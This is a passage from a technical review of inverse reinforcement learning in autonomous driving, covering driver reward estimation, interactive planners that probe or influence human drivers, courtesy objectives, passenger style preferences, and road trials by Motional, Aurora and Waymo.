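The proposed remedy is to base the collision feature on time to collision, which is the gap to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the truck in the example is 40 metres ahead and the driver is catching up at 8 m/s, the time to collision is 5 seconds. The car in the left lane may be only 15 metres behind, but it isn't getting any closer, so its time to collision is infinite. By this measure, moving left reduces the danger, and the same recording would raise the collision weight instead of lowering it. A reward function would also need the time gap, because time to collision is infinite even for two cars travelling 2 metres apart at the same speed.

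Siebinga and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but the Huang study gives it some indirect support. Huang and colleagues' model used risk features based on time instead of distance and looked five seconds ahead, and its predictions were reasonable. They also fixed the collision weight at −10 because this gave better predictions than learning it, as we would expect if fitting tends to push that weight too low. But all of the model's candidate trajectories ended in a lane, so it could not leave the road.

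Morales and Ferreri had a similar problem because their fit ranked options at single moments. It missed effects that build up over a whole run, such as the two riders swapping sides or spinning in place, so they changed several of the fitted weights before using them in the planner.

### Reward estimates and learned predictors

Most current prediction software uses neural networks that learn what drivers tend to do next directly from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes, without estimating a reward. The comparisons above were with simple models, so they don't show whether adding an explicit reward would improve these networks' predictions.

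*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) predicts a car's trajectory using rewards learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its network takes the map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles as input and assigns a reward to each square of a grid around the car. The software then samples many routes across the grid and turns them into a few predicted trajectories. On Argoverse, a collection of urban recordings, the best of six predictions ended an average of 1.17 metres from the car's true position after three seconds. The best of the four networks it was compared with, none of which used a reward, had an error of 1.19 metres.

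A second system from the same group, described in *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), did slightly better than two strong recent networks on a modified version of the newer Argoverse 2 data. Its error after three seconds was 0.53 metres, compared with 0.55 for QCNet and 0.54 for DeMo. On the original Argoverse test, HPNet, a network without a reward, had a lower error, but the new system estimated more accurately which of its predictions were reliable.

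Removing the reward component from this second system raised its error from 1.0 to 2.2 metres. This design therefore depends heavily on the component, but other networks reach similar accuracy without one.

Learning a reward showed its clearest advantage when the road changed. In *GoIRL*, Pei and colleagues edited a recorded scene to close part of the road. Their system stopped predicting that the car would go there, but a conventional network kept predicting it, even though it also had information about the drivable area. This is the benefit expected from learning rewards, although the evidence consists of selected examples.

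Both systems, however, calculate new rewards for each scene. These rewards indicate where a car would probably go, given its recent movement and the road, but they don't provide weights that a planner could use to tell a cautious driver from an aggressive one.

*SocialTraj* estimates the individual driver's angle from three seconds of driving and predicts the next five seconds. Its prediction network also receives the planned path of the self-driving car. The table shows the average distance between the driver's real path and the closest of several predicted paths, for different versions of the system.

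| Version | NGSIM (m) | highD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No angle and no planned path | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Every driver at 0° | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Every driver at 45° | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Every driver at 90° | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Angle estimated for each driver | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The full system beat the best of the six older networks in the comparison, which had errors of 0.35 metres on NGSIM and 0.31 on highD. Most of the improvement over the version without an angle or a planned path didn't require estimating each driver's angle. On NGSIM, treating everyone as prosocial reduced the error from 0.41 to 0.31 metres, and estimating each driver's angle reduced it by another 0.03.

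Some of the remaining gain may come from the planned path. The recorded cars had human drivers, so the "plan" is presumably the path the car went on to take, which already reflects what the other driver did. If the other driver refused to make room, for example, the recorded car stayed behind, and the network could infer the refusal from that path. A self-driving car has to choose its plan before the other driver responds, so its plan can't provide this information.

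These results suggest that explicit rewards can still improve a learned predictor a little, mainly by describing which routes make sense in a scene. The evidence that estimating each driver's own reward parameters helps is much weaker. *SocialTraj* doesn't compare its method with QCNet, DeMo or HPNet, and estimating individual angles improves its predictions by a few centimetres over five seconds. An average over all traffic could hide a larger benefit in the few encounters where one driver has to give way, but *SocialTraj* doesn't report errors for those encounters separately.

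## Experiments with people at the wheel

A person driving in a simulator reacts to what the planner does, unlike a driver in a recording. The experiments so far are small, most with 8 to 21 participants, and the participants knew that a crash couldn't hurt them.

### Planning around the driver's response

Planners that predict where other cars will go and then stay out of their way tend to drive defensively. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that instead predicts how a driver will respond to each plan it considers, then picks the plan with the best result for the car after that response. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the details. The driver's reward function is fitted to people's driving in a simulator, using Levine and Koltun's local approximation.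 The model treats the interaction as a leader–follower game in which the car always leads. It assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few moments, chooses the best response to it and doesn't try to influence the car in return.

The planner has to know how the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan changes slightly. At the best response, the slope of the driver's reward R_H in the driver's own actions u_H is zero. It must still be zero after a small change in the car's actions u_R, which gives

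∂u_H/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

In the earlier example, two drivers had to open up 2 seconds between them. Now one of them is a self-driving car, the cost formula is the same, and both weights on delay are 1. The formula gives −½, so the person gives up half a second more for each second less that the car gives up. At the Nash equilibrium, each gives up 0.67 seconds. A car that plans around the person's response gives up only 0.4 seconds, and the person gives up 0.8. The car's cost falls from 0.89 to 0.80, while the person's rises from 0.89 to 1.28.

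Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control drives, the self-driving car's reward covered only its own driving, such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the other drives, the reward also included a term for a particular effect on the human driver.

| Intended effect on the person | What the car did | Difference from the control drives |
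|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.5 |
| Move left or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Moved towards the open lane, F(2, 227) = 55.6 |
| Cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.4 |

All these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the statistics don't measure how large they were. People's driving changed in the intended direction but did not exactly match that of the model's ideal driver.

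The experiment shows that a car can influence people even when its model of them is imperfect. It is weaker evidence that the estimated weights were right, because almost anyone brakes when a car pulls in front. A simple rule that people avoid obstacles might also have produced the first two effects. The highD test described earlier, in which many refitted copies of this driver model crashed, is a harder test of the weights.

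*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines this work with the study described next. It reports that a car that plans around the driver's response is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. But the original planner used the same weights for every driver. Sadigh acknowledges that some people are much more aggressive than the modeled driver and would not brake for a merging car.

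### Probing to find out who is paying attention

A car can learn more about a driver by doing something that different drivers would react to differently. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the car a reward for this at each step:

reward = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ)

Here b(φ) is the planner's probability that the driver has internal state φ, and H is the entropy of that belief. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the planner is certain of one state and highest when all states are equally likely. When the software adds up the rewards over a plan, the intermediate entropies cancel, so the car is rewarded for ending the plan with less uncertainty than it started with. The last term is the ordinary driving reward, including the penalty for getting too close to other cars, and λ sets its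 weight.

Suppose the planner at the merge assigns equal probability to the driver being cautious and attentive or being inattentive, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the car stays well clear, both kinds of driver carry on as before, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. If the car nudges towards the lane, the attentive driver yields 88% of the time and the inattentive one 10%. Yielding would raise the probability of "attentive" to 0.90, and not yielding would lower it to 0.12. On average, the nudge reduces the entropy by half a bit. If nudging lowers the driving reward by 1.2, as creeping did in the earlier example, the car will nudge only if λ is below about 0.4.

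Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. Their objective is easier to compute than a full POMDP plan, but it rewards gathering information even when the information isn't useful. Their car might nudge toward a driver even if it had no need to change lanes, whereas a POMDP planner would do so only if the driver's response could improve a later decision.

The optimisation produced three manoeuvres. On a highway, the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it. It braked when a driver was behind it in the same lane, and it inched forward at an intersection. For comparison, a passive version of the planner updated its belief in the same way but had no reward for reducing uncertainty. With this planner, the car stayed in its lane in the first case, kept driving straight in the second and waited at the intersection in the third.

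The planner had two driver models. The researchers learned the attentive one through inverse reinforcement learning and made the distracted one by lowering the collision-avoidance weights by hand. This treats distraction as a preference, as if a driver looking at a phone cared less about avoiding crashes. The distracted model still assumes that the driver knows the self-driving car's plan in advance and responds to it a little. A real driver who looks up late might do nothing at first and then brake hard.

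Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the same kind of two-dimensional simulator. Each drove with the active and the passive planner, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both planners, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active planner's estimate was higher than the passive planner's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones.

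People's reactions explain the difference. When the car nudged in or braked, attentive drivers left it more room than distracted drivers did. When it inched into the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it through. With the passive planner, the two groups drove much more alike.

The test statistics are very large for a study of eight people (F was 1,445 for the advantage of probing), presumably because the analysis counted the belief at many moments of each drive as separate evidence. The result is therefore less certain than it looks. It also provides little evidence about reward parameters, because the same people drove both attentively and while distracted by a phone the researchers gave them. Nobody tested whether probing can tell an aggressive driver from a cautious one.

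An average probability of 0.66 is also a weak basis for choosing an action. At the merge, it would imply a 61.5% chance that the driver yields. Merging would then be worth +1.4 if the penalty for a failed merge is 6, but −4.0 if the penalty is 20.

### Provoking or endangering the driver

Braking in front of someone to see whether they are looking at their phone can easily cause a crash. Sadigh and colleagues rely on the driving term in the objective to prevent this, and in their experiment it changed the car's behavior. When the driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane after nudging, braked less hard, or stopped at the intersection and reversed to make space.

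The protection is limited, because the driving term is only one part of a sum and a large enough gain in information can outweigh it. The protection also depends on the planner's belief about the driver, which the probe is supposed to correct. If that belief wrongly favors an attentive driver, the planner will predict that the driver brakes and will underestimate the danger. Sadigh reports that the car's basic reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, sometimes failed to keep the car from getting dangerously close to the other vehicle, colliding with it or leaving the road. A fixed limit on how far the car may intrude, like the one suggested earlier for the merge, would be safer than a penalty.

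It is unknown whether people would put up with being probed. Sadigh and colleagues didn't ask their participants, and they acknowledge that people might react badly.

Probing can also be gentle. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the car had to find out whether a driver alongside wanted to move into its lane, so it slowed slightly and shifted away to make room. A driver who wanted to merge then began to move over, which revealed the driver's intention and let the driver finish the merge sooner, even though the car had no reward for helping. The driver was simulated, but this kind of probe would be a sensible first one to try on people.

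Later studies have done more to improve the method than to test it on human drivers. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a car followed by a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s. Both cars started at 20 m/s. With the driver stuck behind the car, a passive planner's best estimate of the driver's desired speed after 50 seconds was 19.9 m/s. A planner that alternated five seconds of observation with five seconds of probing estimated 23.6 m/s. The car then used the estimate to decide whether to block the driver and push them into the faster lane. The simulated driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which doesn't account for anger. The tests of the 2026 probing planner described earlier didn't involve people either.

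Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, tested people, but not drivers. Their robot moves through a group and tries to estimate each person's personality from how they get around it. In simulation, probing people's reactions reduced the error by 29% compared with watching passively. Two studies with adults supported the idea that the robot could draw out informative behaviour. Ji and colleagues made the robot less aggressive because they recognise a trade-off between probing and people's comfort.

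### Drivers who learn what the car will do

Both 2016 planners assume that a driver's internal state stays the same during the encounter. Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes them. Drivers who don't get angry can still learn from experience that the car won't follow through on a move it starts.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues tested this with the same kind of leader–follower planner in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025). Each participant encountered the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass.

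The car earned more reward the slower the person drove and lost 10 for a collision. The participants earned points for making progress and lost 100 for a collision. The car had access to this scoring, so it could predict that people would yield first.

At first, many people yielded to the car. By the last encounters, the online participants passed it significantly more often, and the people at the wheel got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the drivers' progress, because they had trained without the car until they consistently reached expert-level scores.

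This car obstructed people for no reason they could see, and drivers might be more patient with a car that merges because its lane is ending. They would also seldom meet the same self-driving car 36 times in a row, but they could meet hundreds of cars running the same software, and what they learned from one would apply to all of them.

Sagheb and colleagues propose a planner that estimates the driver's current strategy and also models how that strategy changes in response to the car. It plans over many encounters. In a second experiment, 20 people drove alongside the car in a simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, the new planner maintained its influence on drivers better than existing planners did.

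This solves the engineer's problem but may not help the driver. In the first experiment, people protected themselves by learning to ignore a car that slowed them down for its own benefit. A planner that anticipates this adaptation could take that protection away.

### Taking advantage of cautious drivers

The better a car gets at recognising patient people, the more it can gain by making them wait. In the two-second example, suppose the person minds delay half as much as before, with a weight of 0.5. A car that has learned this weight gives up 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, and the person gives up 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8.

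The probing study has an odd version of this problem, in that attentive drivers made room for the car, while the car backed off for people on their phones. Backing off is the safe choice in the moment, but it gives priority to people who are driving badly.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, trace the problem to the car's objective. Cars that merely stayed out of the way could have a selfish cost function without harming anyone. A car that plans around people's responses can't, because it will cut them off whenever that pays. They add a courtesy term:

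C = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_H is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what it would be in an alternative situation. The car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the alternative, but it gets no reward for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with research showing that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

The choice of alternative can determine the outcome. The three alternatives considered are that the car isn't there, that it does everything it can to help, and that it carries on as it was. In the two-second example with the patient driver, the person would lose nothing under either of the first two, so C_alt is 0. With λ_c set to 1, the car then gives up 0.62 seconds instead of 0.2, and the person gives up 0.92 instead of 1.2.

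Now suppose the alternative is that the car carries on as before, giving up nothing. The person's cost would have been 1.33. Anything the car gives up lowers that cost, so the courtesy term is zero and the car goes back to giving up 0.2 seconds. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated right turn, where the car let the turning driver go first under the two generous alternatives and went first itself under the third.

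In their other simulations, a car with a larger λ_c left a bigger gap when it merged, or merged behind the other driver instead of in front. It also waited to turn left until an oncoming driver had passed. In one simulation, it reversed to block a third car that would have held the driver up. All the drivers were simulated, and the car had their exact cost functions.

On a real road, the car would have to use estimated weights, whose overall scale is uncertain. If the patient driver's fitted weights came out twice as large because that person drives very consistently, the car would give up 0.88 seconds instead of 0.62. It would give up less time for erratic drivers, because their inconsistency would make their fitted weights smaller.

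Sun and colleagues also used recorded traffic to test whether drivers are courteous. They fitted weights to 100 of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80, with and without a courtesy feature. On the other 53, the version with the courtesy feature produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This agrees with the Huang study, in which predictions were worse without the feature that measured how much a driver forced others to brake.

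Adding courtesy to the features changed the other weights. With the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1, the weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. So a driver who appears to care mostly about speed under one set of features can appear to care mostly about comfort under another. Sun and colleagues add that a car perhaps shouldn't copy people's level of courtesy. An engineer could make it more courteous than a typical driver, especially when it is empty.

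Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) tested a simpler version of this idea in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*. They gave their planner a "selfishness factor" that sets how much weight it gives the other driver's reward. In a simulator, 21 people had to change lanes while the self-driving car was trying to move into theirs. At some of the six settings tested, both the car and the person merged faster. Courtesy therefore doesn't always slow the car down, at least when each is in the other's way.

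### How passengers want the car to drive

An engineer who sets a car's reward weights from its owner's driving assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption with 15 students. The students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The students didn't know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to keep them from recognising it.

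Basu and colleagues compared driving styles using a defensiveness score that combined measures such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed. On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. The difference was clear in only two of the four situations, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn after a red light. In another lane change, many participants had driven very defensively and preferred a slightly more aggressive style. One of them did not recognise their own driving and complained that the car left too much room.

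Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one situation. The other six rated their own style highest or joint highest in every situation, so the study doesn't show that copying the owner's style is always wrong.

In each situation, between 80% and 93% of people preferred the driving style they thought was most like their own, but about half or more were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between the style people preferred and the style they thought was theirs was 0.86, while the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives as they think they drive. Another possible explanation is that people assumed whichever style they liked was their own.

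The sample was small and young, and the simulator didn't move. Hard braking and fast turns feel worse in a real car, so people may want a real car to drive more defensively than these results suggest. Participants could choose only among the styles on offer, so the study doesn't show what they would have liked best.

A more recent simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), examined where the car positions itself in its lane. Again, only some people preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and people trusted the car less if it didn't adjust its position for oncoming vehicles. The car's style affected defensive drivers' ratings more than aggressive drivers' ratings. Only 47% of participants clearly noticed general differences between the styles, and another 50% partly noticed them.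 For many passengers, how closely the car matches their own style may matter less than whether it responds sensibly to traffic.

Both studies found that preferences depend on the situation, so one "defensiveness" setting for each owner might not be enough. A reward function could account for some of this variation, because the same weights produce different driving in different traffic. But the weights would have to describe how the person likes to be driven, and the person's own driving may not show that.

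Asking people to compare trajectories avoids this problem. In a method from Sadigh's dissertation, the software shows a person two trajectories in the same traffic and asks which is better. The method assumes that the person chooses between them according to the usual exponential rule.

For example, one ride might take 2 seconds longer while the other adds 2 units of closeness. A passenger with a closeness weight of 2 would choose the slower ride 88% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.5 only 27% of the time. If both weights seemed equally likely beforehand, choosing the slower ride would raise the probability of the higher weight to 0.77, regardless of how the passenger drives.

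The software designs each pair so that either answer rules out as many of the remaining possible weights as possible. In simulation, this method found the right weights faster than choosing pairs at random or from a fixed list. It still requires a series of questions, which a car's owner could answer before the first trip.

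## Trials on real roads

At least two companies have used a learned reward to control vehicles on public roads: Motional, which develops self-driving taxis, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. In both cases, the reward is the vehicle's own objective, not an estimate of another driver's preferences.

### Learning a style from the owner

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) wanted owners to set a car's style by driving it themselves. Tuning accelerations, following distances and lane-change speeds by hand is slow and error-prone. Their software fits the weights of a cost function to one person's driving, then plans trajectories that minimise that cost. It fits the weights using only the best trajectory, the shortcut described earlier.

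The method learned and reproduced different driving styles from real drivers' data. This tested how well the weights fit, but not how safely a car would drive with them. Copying a driver's style also assumes that owners want to be driven the way they drive, which the passenger experiments call into question.

### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents Motional's planner DriveIRL, which generates candidate trajectories, discards the unsafe ones and scores the rest with a learned reward.

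The software generates the candidates by combining constant accelerations, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², with curves that bring the car back to the centre of its lane. A typical scene produces 50 to 150 candidates. They all return to the planned route, so the planner controls the car's speed and following distance but doesn't decide whether to change lanes.

The safety filter then calculates what would happen if the car followed a candidate for one second and braked at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles braked at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the candidate holds that speed, the self-driving car would cover 15 metres in the first second and 45 while braking. The car ahead would stop in 32 metres, so the initial gap must be at least 29 metres, including the 1.5-metre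 margin. The real figure is a few metres higher because the filter makes the braking build up gradually. This check doesn't use the learned reward, so a bad reward can't override it.

A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining candidates. Its inputs are the time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, the harshest jerk, the strongest sideways acceleration, continuity with the last second of driving, and how closely the car keeps to the speed limit. The network turns each of these into a score yᵢ between −1 and 1, and the reward is

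R(ζ) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ(ζ)

This looks like the usual weighted sum, but the weights are harder to interpret because the network also learns the y's, and each y can depend on the other inputs.

Phan-Minh and colleagues fitted the network with the maximum-entropy formula, treating the safe candidate closest to the human's path as the driver's choice. They also multiplied each moment's contribution by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model gives to that choice. A moment with a P of 0.9 counts for 1% of its normal weight and one with a P of 0.1 counts for 81%, so the fit concentrates on the moments the model gets wrong.

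The data were 556 hours of skilled driving in central Las Vegas, split into 182,032 clips of 11 seconds each, with lane changes excluded. Training used three fifths of the clips. The result is one shared reward for careful professional driving, whereas Kuderer and colleagues fitted a separate one to each driver.

In 3,000 simulated test scenes, the planner had a collision rate of 0.001 with the filter and 0.003 without it, compared with 0.005 for the Intelligent Driver Model. The other cars in these scenes repeated their recorded movements and could not react.

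A second simulation somewhat supports Siebinga and colleagues' proposal to measure danger by time to collision. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision from the version of the planner that had no filter, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055. Removing the information about the car ahead more than doubled the tailgating rate, which fits the earlier point that time to collision is not enough at low closing speeds.

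Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip, a busy street lined with hotels and casinos. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the rules of the trial required a person to drive. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it.

### A longer trial with tree search

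Those distances are too short to show how safe the planner was. In a later Motional study, *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) drove more than 500 miles around Las Vegas with four planners. DriveIRL with its filter needed a safety takeover every 6.76 miles on average. At that rate, more than a third of 6.9-mile drives would need no takeover.

The new planner, TreeIRL, keeps the learned scorer and replaces the candidate generator. Many of DriveIRL's candidates braked or accelerated too much for the scene, and sometimes the filter left no good ones. TreeIRL builds each candidate by choosing one of five levels of jerk every half second for eight seconds, which allows about 150 billion sequences. A Monte Carlo tree search with hand-set weights explores the promising ones in about 10 milliseconds and passes 100 candidates to the scorer. The scorer was trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving.

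| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL, no filter | 64.3 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1.05 |
| Tree search without the learned reward | 115.8 | 7.68 | 1.40 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 2.42 |

The planners in the last two rows generate candidates in the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of the learned reward. With it, the car went more than twice as far between takeovers and the ride was more comfortable. The first row shows that a learned reward alone is not enough for safety.

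The numbers of takeovers are small: 45 for DriveIRL without the filter, 13 with it, and 15 for each of the other two planners. They also depend on the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues simulated the takeovers again and found that many would not have ended in a collision. The planners performed much more similarly in 717 simulations of the whole driving system, averaging between 0.03 and 0.05 front collisions per run. Tomov and colleagues report that TreeIRL has a safety advantage of close to a hundredfold over DriveIRL, but that figure covers only failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The advantage is about 12-fold for all safety takeovers.

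Neither Motional study tests estimates of other drivers' rewards. DriveIRL predicts other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model. TreeIRL uses a network that learned to imitate recorded traffic, takes only its most likely prediction, and assumes the other cars will follow it whatever the self-driving car does. A planner built this way can allow for a driver cutting in, but not for the chance that a driver would make room if it moved first. Tomov and colleagues accepted this limit to save computing time. It did little harm in lane following, but it would matter more at a ramp merge, where the main question is whether other drivers will make room.

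### A learned reward on driverless trucks

Aurora uses the same general design commercially. Its chief scientist, Drew Bagnell, co-wrote the 2008 paper on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that Aurora's truck software proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them and follows the best one, many times a second. The software ranks them using a reward fitted to expert driving by the maximum-entropy method.

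Expert driving contains few emergencies, so Aurora's engineers also write fixed rules for cases such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on an interstate. For other unusual scenes, people label which behaviour is better in a virtual test, and the software learns from those preferences.

Aurora's trucks had passed 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). That is far more driving than in the Motional trials, and it shows that a reward learned from people can be part of a working commercial system. How much the reward contributes is unclear, because the fixed rules, sensors and predictions also affect the result, and Aurora may have changed its 2024 design.

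### People following automated cars

All the recordings in the earlier tests show people responding to other people. *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (Wen, Jian and He, 2023) examines whether people drive differently behind an automated car. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes recordings from its cars' sensors. From these, Wen and colleagues took 264 cases of a person following a Waymo car and 1,376 of a person following another human driver. Each lasted at least 15 seconds on a straight stretch of highway without lane changes.

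The researchers sorted most of the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups and used inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function for each group. At 12 to 16 m/s, non-aggressive drivers preferred a gap of 22 to 28 metres behind a Waymo car, compared with 14 to 20 metres behind a human-driven car. Aggressive drivers also preferred longer gaps behind Waymo cars, and preferred to drive 2.0 to 2.5 m/s slower than the car ahead. The researchers separately fitted the Intelligent Driver Model and found significant differences in maximum acceleration and desired time gap.

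The way the drivers were grouped may explain much of this. Wen and colleagues sorted the drivers separately for each kind of leading car, and 56% of those behind Waymo cars were in the aggressive group, compared with 29% of those behind human-driven cars. The last two rows of this table combine the groups, weighting each by its size.

| Drivers | Cases | Average gap (m) | Average time gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
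| Non-aggressive, behind a Waymo car | 89 | 21.7 | 2.75 |
| Non-aggressive, behind a person | 892 | 18.2 | 2.69 |
| Aggressive, behind a Waymo car | 112 | 14.1 | 2.24 |
| Aggressive, behind a person | 358 | 12.9 | 1.98 |
| Both groups, behind a Waymo car | 201 | 17.4 | 2.46 |
| Both groups, behind a person | 1,250 | 16.7 | 2.48 |

Within each group, people left more room behind Waymo cars, but overall the time gaps were almost identical. One explanation is that the drivers labeled "non-aggressive" behind Waymo cars were more cautious than those given the same label behind people. A real effect is still possible, because averages can hide differences in how drivers accelerate and brake. But the study doesn't establish that people's rewards change when the car ahead is automated.

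Even if people do drive differently around Waymo cars, what they care about may not have changed. A Waymo car may brake more gently than a person, and a driver with the same reward weights would then accept a different gap. Wen and colleagues add that their clips are short, that they studied only one operator's cars, and that drivers might react differently to other control software.

The possibility still matters for weights learned before automated cars were common, including those from NGSIM's 2005 recordings. If the cautious driver at the merge comes to believe that self-driving cars back off three times out of four, the driver yields 27% of the time instead of 88%, as in the earlier example of a driver who expects the merging car to drop back. The closeness weight hasn't changed. Participants in the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues learned to pass the car in much the same way.

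Refitting the parameters to newer recordings would help, and operators have plenty of them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual driving it used to rely on. Operators would have to keep refitting, though, because people's expectations will change again when the cars' behaviour does.

### What operators disclose about predicting other drivers

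A search of Waymo's, Aurora's, Motional's and Torc's public descriptions of their software found no deployed system that estimates reward parameters for each driver. The search did not cover Tesla, Zoox, Wayve, Mobileye or Baidu, and companies keep many details secret, so such a system may exist.

These companies do describe using large learned models for prediction. Waymo's system combines camera, lidar and radar data in one network and uses a second, trained using Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes. Another part of the model, the "World Decoder", predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer of software on the car then checks the chosen trajectory. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) likewise lists the car's driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do as outputs of the same model. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170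 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025.

According to Motional, leading companies use transformer or diffusion models to predict what road users will do, and increasingly extend these models to propose the car's own path. Both kinds of neural network can generate several plausible futures. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, trains its software end to end by reinforcement learning and adds rule-based guardrails.

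Such a model may still reflect a driver's character. If a car has been tailgating and changing lanes, a network given the last few seconds of its movement can learn to predict a lower chance that it will yield. But the network doesn't represent this as a weight on time or closeness that an engineer could read or reuse in another situation.

Waymo also trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, but these apply to the car's own actions and don't represent what any particular other driver wants.

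### Accuracy, inspection and rare situations

As described earlier, estimating each driver's own reward improved a learned predictor by only a few centimetres on recorded traffic. Results for the car's own driving are similarly close. *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduced a Waymo test in which planners propose a path through a rare situation and receive a score based on human ratings. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists leading published results on this test. IRL-VLA, which learns a reward by inverse reinforcement learning and uses it in training, scored 7.89, and the best method scored 8.046. The systems differ in many other ways, so the 2% gap is weak evidence about the value of the learned reward. The test also doesn't let other drivers respond to the proposed path.

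A closed-loop comparison by Tomov and colleagues gives more support to using rewards. In 7,051 simulated scenes, a network that only imitated human driving had a collision rate of 0.05, against 0.01 for TreeIRL, though both stayed about equally close to the human's path. Their version of Gigaflow, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, often left the drivable area and gave an uncomfortable ride. But they had to build that version themselves because the original code was unavailable, and both networks were much smaller than Waymo's. Waymo's record is better evidence for large learned models. The company reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and it does not describe estimating individual drivers' rewards.

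The strongest argument for explicit parts is that engineers can inspect them. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives the example of a vehicle that fails to move at a green light. If a single network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, engineers can only add training data and hope that the problem goes away. If the software makes separate predictions along the way, they can find out whether it failed to detect the light, misclassified its colour, or predicted that another driver would run a red light. They can also test each prediction separately, so three predictions with ten possible cases each need 30 tests instead of the 1,000 needed to cover every combination.

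This is an argument for predictions that people can check, which a learned model can also provide. Alongside its internal codes, Waymo's model produces objects, road layouts and their properties, which Waymo uses to validate the car's trajectories. But a learned reward can be opaque. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) takes a planner trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of driving and treats it as a black box that needs explaining. The planner scores how human-like each trajectory is, but the score doesn't show an engineer why one trajectory beat another. A handful of weights on named features would be easier to interpret, but developers of planners that drive in dense traffic have moved away from them.

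Splitting the software into parts can also discard useful information. In the narrative review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) notes that perception software often passes on only a box and a label for each object. From these, a planner can't detect whether a driver has glanced towards the ramp, however good its model of attention is. A network that receives the camera images might learn to use that cue.

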